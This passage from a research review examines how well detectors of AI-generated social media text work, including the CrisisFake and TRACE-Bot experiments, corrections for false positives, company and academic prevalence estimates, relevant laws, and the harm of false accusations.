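The researchers first reduced the original post to its facts so that the new one would not just paraphrase it. For example, they turned a post about an earthquake in the Philippines into a list of the disaster type, place, magnitude (7.2) and death toll (82). A version of Qwen fine-tuned on posts about other disasters then wrote a new post from the list. The emotional version of another post only added "A worrying development" to the start of the generated text.

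#### Existing detectors

The researchers ran Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars with models from five families, and asked instruction-following models from four of those families to judge the posts directly. The AUCs of these 14 detectors ranged from 0.402 to 0.517. OSM-Det, which was designed for social media, had an AUC of 0.521. At its usual cut-off, it flagged 39.0% of the AI posts and 37.8% of the human posts.

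Choosing new cut-offs did not help. The researchers used 6,000 posts about 42 other disasters to set cut-offs that would flag at most 5% of human posts. On the main dataset, the most sensitive of the 14 detectors then caught 3.6% of AI posts and flagged 5.5% of human ones, which is worse than flagging posts at random.

Mistaken labels cannot explain this failure, because OSM-Det had learned to separate human from generated text almost perfectly on AIGTBench, and *CrisisFake* records the origin of each post. The differences a detector learns from one collection may be absent from another, so it can fail on the new collection even when the labels in both are correct.

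The test was hard because the posts averaged only 13 to 17 words and many of the human posts about disasters read like headlines, which a fine-tuned model can easily imitate. In 7% of cases the generated post was identical to the proofread human one, so no text detector could have told them apart. All the generated posts came from one family of models. The results are good evidence that detectors can fail completely on short factual posts, but they don't show how often this happens with longer or more personal ones.

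#### Style and origin

Comparing versions of the same post shows what changes a detector's score. These are the average scores from Fast-DetectGPT running on Gemma models. Higher scores mean more machine-like text.

| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| Original | −3.79 |
| Proofread | −3.74 |
| Generated | −3.45 |
| Emotional | −3.93 |

The generated posts correctly scored 0.34 higher than the originals. Adding emotion then lowered their scores by 0.48, which more than erased that gap, so the emotional AI posts scored as more human on average than posts people had written.

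Emotion does not always make text look human, however. Binoculars gave the emotional posts slightly more machine-like scores when it ran on Llama models, and about the same scores when it ran on Gemma. Proofreading had little effect on any detector examined, which is reassuring for people who use a model to correct their spelling, but the model left about half of the posts unchanged.

#### Retraining on disaster posts

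The researchers then retrained OSM-Det's final layer on posts about other disasters, which raised its AUC from 0.521 to 0.817. With a stricter cut-off, it caught 28.1% of AI posts and wrongly flagged 1.7% of human ones. The detector seemed to have learned to recognise generated disaster posts.

They then built a much cruder classifier, which used only a post's length in words and characters and whether it contained a hashtag, a link, a username, a long dash or a stray "RT", the old abbreviation for a retweet. This classifier had an AUC of 0.784 at separating original posts from generated ones, compared with 0.733 for the retrained OSM-Det.

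The generator sometimes produced retweets of nonexistent users, and the researchers deleted the usernames but accidentally left the stray "RT", which appeared in 10.8% of AI posts and no human ones. When they removed these markers, along with hashtags, links, usernames and dashes, and retrained the detector, its AUC for distinguishing original from generated posts fell to 0.594.

Its AUC across all four versions was still 0.735, but the emotional posts probably account for most of that. The overall AUC is the average of the AUCs for the four pairings of a human version with an AI version. If the proofread posts scored like the originals, the AUC for emotional posts against human ones is about 0.88. The detector was apparently much better at detecting an added emotional phrase than the generator's plain prose.

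Removing surface features may also have removed some valid evidence of machine generation. Hashtags appeared in 46% of the original posts and 29% of the generated ones, which could partly reflect how this model writes. A detector could reasonably use that difference, but an operator could eliminate it by asking the model for more hashtags.

### Combining text scores with behaviour

When wording is weak evidence, a detector can also use evidence about the account. *TRACE-Bot*, from April 2026, does this to detect accounts driven by language models. GPT-2 converts the text of an account's profile into numbers. A second network processes the account's other details, such as its follower count, along with a summary of its behaviour and the scores that Fast-DetectGPT and GLTR gave its tweets.

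To measure behaviour, the program writes an account's history as a string of letters, with O for an original tweet, R for a retweet and P for a reply, and then compresses the string. A regular history such as ORPORPORP shrinks more than an irregular one, so the amount of compression indicates how repetitive the account is. The program summarises the text scores by their average, spread, highest and lowest values, and the share above a cut-off.

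The combined detector correctly classified 449 of the 456 fox8 test accounts (98.46%). The researchers then retrained it without some of the evidence.

| Evidence used | Accuracy on fox8 | Accuracy on BotSim-24 |
|---|---|---|
| Profile, behaviour and text scores | 98.46% | 97.50% |
| Profile and behaviour | 98.03% | 98.45% |
| Profile only | 98.46% | 99.00% |
| Behaviour only | 88.16% | 55.00% |
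| Text scores only | 82.24% | 79.50% |

On fox8, the detector did as well with profile data alone as with all its data, and on BotSim-24, the dataset of simulated bots, it did slightly better. Small differences mean little, since the paper also gives a second accuracy figure, 98.75%, for the full detector on BotSim-24 with the same data split. The high accuracy is not evidence that the text scores work well, because adding them to the profile and behaviour data changed the fox8 result by a net two accounts.

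#### Do the different sources inflate the accuracy?

The fox8 bots were active in 2023, while the human accounts came from four datasets that other researchers had collected by about 2019. The profile text and features such as the creation date, number of tweets and preferred language could therefore reveal which dataset an account came from. For example, one bot that *TRACE-Bot* discusses had "Web3" and "SBF" in its biography. SBF is a cryptocurrency executive who was little known before 2019, so a human profile saved in 2018 was unlikely to mention him.

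*TRACE-Bot* randomly split each dataset into training and test accounts, so any such difference would have helped in both. It reports no test of a detector trained on one dataset and used to classify accounts from the other.

The profile could also be useful for legitimate reasons. The fox8 bots promoted cryptocurrency, and the bot in the example followed far more accounts than followed it, which are sensible grounds for suspicion in any year. The 98.46% score probably overstates how well the detector would work on new accounts, but these experiments don't show by how much. A fairer test would compare the bots with people tweeting about cryptocurrency in the same months.

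### Finding campaigns among individual posts

Before language models were common, investigators could often find a campaign by its repeated wording. *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* describes one such method for tweets, which converts each tweet into numbers that represent its meaning, links tweets with a similarity of at least 0.9 and looks for groups of linked tweets. It identified 14,213 campaign tweets in a collection about #StopTheSteal, the slogan of people who denied that Donald Trump had lost the 2020 US election. The method could miss a campaign that changes its arguments as well as its words, because its tweets could fall below the similarity threshold.

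*Coordination patterns reveal online political astroturfing across the world* explains why many astroturfing campaigns were repetitive. Astroturfing means disguising an organised campaign as a spontaneous movement. The participants often lack personal commitment to the cause, so they put little effort into creating distinctive characters or varying their behaviour. Language models can easily reword posts, which weakens this explanation for text, but participants may still post at the same times or on the same subjects.

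#### The design of the PLOS ONE study

In *Tracing artificial campaigns in social media streams* (PLOS ONE), Grimme (2026) looks for campaigns that use a language model to write their individual messages. He mixed GPT-generated messages with real social media posts and compared several detectors on single messages. A version of RoBERTa performed best.

The next step is to combine the detector's results by user, period and topic. A burst of flagged messages about a new topic, from a few accounts within an hour, is harder to dismiss than a single flagged message, which may well be a mistake. Grimme calls such small bursts micro-campaigns. He planted artificial ones in streams, and his method recovered clear patterns of them.

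Planted campaigns are useful because the researcher knows which posts were planted. Researchers also need them because test material is scarce, which Pohl, Assenmacher and colleagues, in *Artificial Social Media Campaign Creation for Benchmarking and Challenging Detection Approaches*, blame on platforms' strict rules on sharing data. They propose building artificial campaigns from parts of real ones. But how well results on planted campaigns apply to real ones depends on how similar the two are, and a real operator may use another generator or edit the messages before posting them.

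#### How far the election findings can be checked

Grimme also applied the method to posts about the 2024 US presidential election. He reports that AI-generated content increased and that activity was coordinated across users, periods and emerging topics. These findings are harder to verify than the results on planted campaigns, because nobody has a record of how each real post was written.

An increase in flagged posts does not have to mean an increase in generated ones. If g is the share of posts that are generated, then

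share flagged = recall × g + false positive rate × (1 − g)

A detector with a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 5% flags 8% of all posts when 4% are generated. It flags about 10.9% if the share of generated posts rises to 7.8%, but also if that share stays at 4% and the false positive rate rises to 8%. The false positive rate could rise like this during an election, when people move to new subjects and more of them repeat slogans or post polished campaign messages. The disaster posts showed how strongly a change of style can affect scores.

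Grouping the posts does not remove this problem. If a detector tends to flag a certain kind of message, such as a formal statement of support, its mistakes will be concentrated among the users and topics where such messages are common. Supporters who all post the same human-written message one evening could look like an AI-driven campaign.

Shared links or accidentally posted refusals like those in fox8 might confirm some of the clusters, and a platform's own records might show how certain accounts posted. Researchers could also run the same detector on posts from the 2016 election, when language models could not yet write convincing political messages. Nearly every post it classified as written by a modern language model would be a false positive. If flagged posts also became more frequent and formed clusters as that election approached, the 2024 pattern would be much weaker evidence of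 generated campaigns.

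## What a positive result does and does not show

A flag from a text detector is evidence that a program wrote a post's text. The strength of that evidence depends on the detector's error rates and on how common machine-generated posts are among those it checks. Even a correct flag does not show who published the post, whether it is true or whether readers mind.

### What "generated" leaves open

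Much generated text seems to come from people posting as themselves. *AI Content Is Everywhere on Social Media, Especially LinkedIn* (Spero, 2026) reports that LinkedIn had the largest share of AI text among five platforms tested with a detector made by Spero's company, Pangram. Spero concludes that people are more willing to post AI text on sites where they use their real names than on casual or anonymous ones, although the detector could not show that people ran the accounts.

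A generated post can be true. *When Detection Fails* (2025) notes that the opinions in an astroturfing campaign are not necessarily false. Some generated posts mislead nobody, such as tweets from a labelled parody account or an honest message that its author put through a translation program.

Readers may respond well to generated posts. In *AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity*, Wu, Ng and colleagues (2026) scored nearly a million LinkedIn posts from 0 to 1 for signs of AI writing and compared posts by the same author. Each rise of 0.1 in the score was associated with 1.5% more reactions and comments. Higher-scoring posts were also longer, contained fewer links and more often asked readers to comment, share or follow, and such features accounted for 92% of the association. But engagement is a poor measure of what people want to read, because a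 post can collect comments by asking for them.

A negative result doesn't clear an account of spam or automation. A text detector should give a negative result for spam that a person wrote and for scripture that an app posts. Some posts never receive a score because they are too short. Spero left out posts shorter than about 50 words, as did Wu and colleagues.

### How many flags are correct

Suppose a detector checks 10,000 posts, of which 5% are generated. It has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 5%.

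| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated posts | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| Human-written posts | 475 | 9,025 | 9,500 |
| Total | 925 | 9,075 | 10,000 |

Only 450 of the 925 flagged posts, or 49%, are generated. The detector rarely flags a human post, but human posts outnumber generated ones 19 to 1. If 40% of the posts were generated, the same detector would flag 3,600 generated posts and 300 human ones, and 92% of its flags would be correct. A moderator therefore can't judge a flag from the detector's error rates alone.

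### From flagged posts to the true share

The detector in the example flags 9.25% of posts, although only 5% are generated. Anyone who knows both error rates can work back to the true share:

share generated = (share flagged − false positive rate) / (recall − false positive rate)

Here that gives (0.0925 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.0425 / 0.85 = 0.05. Statisticians call this the Rogan-Gladen adjustment.

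If the detector still flags 9.25% of posts but the researcher has the wrong value for one of its error rates, the answer will be wrong too.

| Assumed false positive rate | Assumed recall | Estimated share generated |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 90% | 7.2% |
| 4% | 90% | 6.1% |
| 5% | 90% | 5.0% |
| 6% | 90% | 3.9% |
| 7% | 90% | 2.7% |
| 5% | 80% | 5.7% |

An error of two percentage points in the false positive rate can nearly halve the estimate, while an error of ten points in recall changes it by less than one point. Assuming a false positive rate of 10% would make the estimate negative, which would show that something is wrong.

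Researchers often measure a detector's false positive rate on text from before ChatGPT, and it can be far from the benchmark rate. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, set an open detector to flag 1% of human text in benchmark data. Among web pages from before 2022, it flagged 4.5% of pages in English and 28.5% of pages in both English and another language. The mistakes clustered within particular websites, which suggests page templates triggered some of them.

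The same correction may not suit every kind of text. When *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* (2026) applied the correction to computer science papers, one method wrongly estimated that 13.1% of review papers from 2020 to 2022 were generated, compared with 1.9% of other papers. Using the average for both groups would have overstated AI use in reviews.

Recall is harder to measure because nobody has a complete set of known generated posts from a live platform. Visokay and colleagues' main detector had been trained on part of one benchmark, which was excluded from their recall estimate. Including it would have raised estimated recall on fully generated English text from 0.725 to 0.899 and lowered the estimated share of AI pages by roughly a fifth.

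### The companies' estimates

On December 3, 2026, GPTZero, which sells AI detection, published the largest recent count of flagged posts. *Scrolling through ghosts* (Cui, 2026) reports that from July to October the company's detector flagged 18% of the posts it scanned on LinkedIn, Facebook, X, YouTube and Reddit. The share on LinkedIn alone was 42%.

These posts are not a random sample. According to GPTZero's help page, its browser extension scans posts as logged-in users scroll past them, so the sample depends on what those users follow and what each platform's algorithm shows them. People who install an AI detector may also differ from other users. For example, more of them may work in technology, where their contacts may use AI more.

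The reported growth also needs careful interpretation. *More than 40% of LinkedIn posts flagged as AI-generated* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that the flagged share rose from about 10% early in the year to 19% in July, but the first figure averaged three platforms and the second averaged five, including Facebook, where the share was 25%. *AI Writes Almost Half of LinkedIn Posts Despite Slop Crackdown* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) avoids this problem by giving figures for LinkedIn alone, about 30% in March and 42% in July, although the extension's users may have changed between those months.

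The correction shows which of GPTZero's figures depend most on the error rates. The table assumes a recall of 90% and uses two false positive rates, neither of which was measured on GPTZero's detector.

| Platform | Flagged | Estimate with 1% false positives | Estimate with 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 42% | 46% | 44% |
| Facebook | 25% | 27% | 24% |
| X | 13% | 13% | 9% |
| Reddit, YouTube | about 5% | about 4% | about 0% |

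LinkedIn's figure hardly moves, so false positives of this size couldn't explain it. On Reddit and YouTube, they could account for every flag.

Pangram's July 2026 report used a similar sample of 1,002,627 posts from users who had agreed to share their scans. Its detector classified 13.8% of them as AI-generated, and more than 40% of LinkedIn posts over 250 words. On Reddit, it classified 98.1% of replies as human but 11.6% of top-level posts as AI. Replies made up 72% of the Reddit items, so a user who reads mainly top-level posts would see a much higher share of AI text than the platform's overall 4.4%.

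Pangram puts its false positive rate at 0.01%, according to PPC Land. If that rate holds for social media posts, correcting for false positives would barely change Pangram's figures. The rate has some outside support from a test by Visokay and colleagues, which found that a later version, Pangram 4, flagged two of 20,100 web pages from before 2022. But the test covered only web pages with at least 500 characters of text, and many posts are shorter. The same version caught only 71% of the AI text in a benchmark of other languages, so Pangram's figures may be too low where people don't post in English.

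AdNews' *More than four in five LinkedIn posts now likely AI-generated* (2026) reports that a third company, Originality.ai, classified 81.2% of 5,000 LinkedIn posts from July as likely AI, compared with GPTZero's 42% for the same month. Originality.ai's sample covered nine topics and excluded posts under 100 words. That may explain part of the gap, but a factor of two suggests that the detectors also differ in what they classify as AI.

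All three companies have a commercial interest in the subject. GPTZero's product page, for example, shows a countdown based on "current AI growth rates" and instructions for installing its extension. The companies also choose the sample, the cut-off and the headline, so estimates from people who don't sell detectors are a useful check. A commercial interest doesn't make the figures wrong, and sellers also have a reason to avoid false positives, which annoy customers.

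### Academic estimates

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Are We in the AI-Generated Text World Already?*, trained the detector OSM-Det and applied it to about 2.4 million posts from 2022 to 2024. They also measured its false positive rate on each platform, so for the correction we only have to assume its recall, here 90%.

| Platform | Flagged at the end of the period | False positive rate | Estimated share generated |
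|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 37.03% | 1.82% | 39.9% |
| Quora | 38.95% | 1.36% | 42.4% |
| Reddit | 2.45% | 1.70% | 0.8% |

The correction removes about two thirds of Reddit's figure. OSM-Det flagged 1.31% of Reddit comments in January 2022, before ChatGPT was released, and using that as the false positive rate gives a corrected share of 1.3% instead. Either way, the share was small. These false positive rates apply only to similar material, since the same detector flagged more than a third of the human-written posts about disasters in *CrisisFake*.

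*Machines in the Crowd* excluded Reddit comments shorter than 250 tokens, which left 9 million of 38 million, and counted a comment as generated only if the detector gave it a probability of at least 0.99. The highest monthly share of comments counted as generated in any community was about 9%, and in the politics community it never exceeded 1.28%. Because the cut-off is so strict, these figures are closer to a minimum for long comments than to an estimate for Reddit as a whole.

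*Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* instead compared changes over time in two kinds of community. If a detector makes the same mistakes in both throughout, those mistakes cancel out. Detector scores for 223,775 comments did not rise faster in communities where people seek information than in the others. The comparison can't measure the share of generated comments in either group, and it would miss an equal rise in both.

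For LinkedIn, Wu and colleagues' data can be used to estimate the true share of AI-generated posts. Their detector put 23.16% of posts from June 2025 to February 2026 in its highest class, "AI-generated", along with 6.56% of posts from before ChatGPT. The true share would be about 20% if the detector caught 90% of AI-generated posts, and about 26% if it caught 70%. That is not far below GPTZero's 30% for March 2026. The classes for lighter AI editing are much less reliable. The detector put only 41.9% of the older posts in the "human-written" class, although people had almost certainly written nearly all of them.

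There is therefore strong evidence that a substantial share of longer LinkedIn posts is machine-generated, but only weak evidence on whether that share is closer to a quarter or a half. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (2026) appropriately limits its aim to measuring detectable AI use, not all AI use.

### Rules about accounts and rules about text

Laws and platform policies use different notions, so a detector's flag is relevant to some of them and nearly useless for others.

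California's bot disclosure law, in force since July 2019, applies to bots, which it defines as automated online accounts whose actions or posts are all, or substantially all, not the result of a person. It prohibits using a bot to mislead people in California about its artificial identity in order to deceive them about a message's content and so encourage a purchase or influence a vote. An operator who clearly discloses the bot is not liable. The law can apply to a bot that posts a sales pitch written by a person, but not to a person who pastes in a pitch written by a chatbot. Many cyborg accounts probably fall outside the law too.

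Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of text generators to mark their output in a machine-readable way, except where the tool assists with standard editing or doesn't substantially alter what the user wrote. Organisations and professionals who publish generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose that it is artificial, unless a person has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility. Private, non-professional use is exempt. The Act's definition of "deep fake" covers only images, audio and video, so deepfake text falls under these text rules.

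The Act, as adopted in 2024, applied these duties from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving providers of generators already on the market until February 2027 to add the marks, but it did not propose extending the deadline for publishers. Whether unmarked output from an older generator breaches the Act in December 2026 depends on the transition period legislators finally adopted.

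Platforms treat automated accounts, AI-generated media and spam separately. In 2022, Twitter introduced a label that operators could use to declare that an account was automated, but the label doesn't show whether a machine wrote the text of its posts. The AI labels that TikTok and Meta introduced in 2023 and 2024 were mainly for realistic images, video and audio. According to Spero, Reddit's spam policy removes accounts that automatically generate spam replies but misses AI-written top-level posts because people publish fewer of them.

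LinkedIn, which used to promote a "Write with AI" button, has moved towards judging posts by whether readers want them. In July 2026 it dropped some of its AI publishing features and let users mark posts as likely slop, meaning low-quality AI content, according to MediaPost's *LinkedIn Reverses Approach To AI-Generated Content* (2026). Kitson (2026), in *LinkedIn says it has reduced AI slop by 40%*, reports that users marked posts this way more than a million times within weeks and that the visibility of content identified as slop fell by 40%. This is compatible with GPTZero's steady 42%, because a post can be machine-generated without anyone considering it slop.

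| Rule | What it covers | Evidence of a breach |
|---|---|---|
| California's bot law | Undisclosed bot accounts that deceive people to sell something or influence a vote | Records of the posting software, and evidence of the operator's intent |
| EU marking duty | Output of text generators | Unmarked text obtained directly from the provider's system |
| EU disclosure duty | Undisclosed generated text on matters of public interest | The publisher's records of how it produced and reviewed the text |
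| Reddit's spam policy | Automated spam | Posting rates and repeated behaviour across an account |
| LinkedIn's slop option | AI content that readers find poor | Readers' reports, though the main result is lower visibility |

A text detector could help an investigator decide which publishers to ask about the EU disclosure duty, but it could not show that nobody had reviewed a text. It would help even less under the California law, because the investigator must first establish that software ran the account.

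### False accusations

Readers also penalize suspected AI use themselves. Watkins, in *How An AI Detector Made Me Trust People Less*, describes "Pangramming", which means running people's posts through Pangram and exposing them for supposed AI use. Deccan Chronicle reports that a software engineer in Manchester told Bloomberg he doesn't open posts his detection tool flags. An author whose post was wrongly flagged would lose him as a reader without learning why.

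The reliability of such an accusation depends heavily on the detector's false positive rate. If 5% of posts are generated and a detector with 90% recall wrongly flags one human post in 10,000, about 99.8% of its flags are correct. If it wrongly flags one in 100, 83% are correct. The relevant rate is the one for people who write like the accused. If a detector flags a fifth of the human posts in some unusually formal style, and generated posts are no more common in that style, only 19% of its flags there are correct, even if its average false positive rate is low.

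In *A Large Scale Social Web Audit of AI Generated Text Detection Systems*, Dutta, Jaimini and colleagues (2026) used the dates of posts to check a range of detectors. They found that the detectors produced many false positives and flagged liberal political posts more often than conservative ones. A platform that automatically removed flagged posts could therefore favour one side of a political argument without intending to.

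Detectors can also flag people who use AI only to tidy their writing. *Almost AI, Almost Human* (2025) tested 12 detectors and found that they often flagged human text that a model had polished very slightly. Proofreading made little difference to the detectors examined in *CrisisFake*, so the risk varies with the detector and the amount of editing. A person accused of posting machine-generated text may therefore have written it themselves and used a model only to edit it.

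A public accusation can do damage before anyone resolves it. In October 2026, days after the award, the Caine Prize for African Writing put its winning story under review because a journalist had reported that a commercial detector flagged nearly all of it. Visokay and colleagues report that the author denied using AI and that the organisers had not yet reached a conclusion. A story's author may have drafts or an edit history to show, but few people keep such records for a social media post, so an innocent user may have no way to prove they wrote it.
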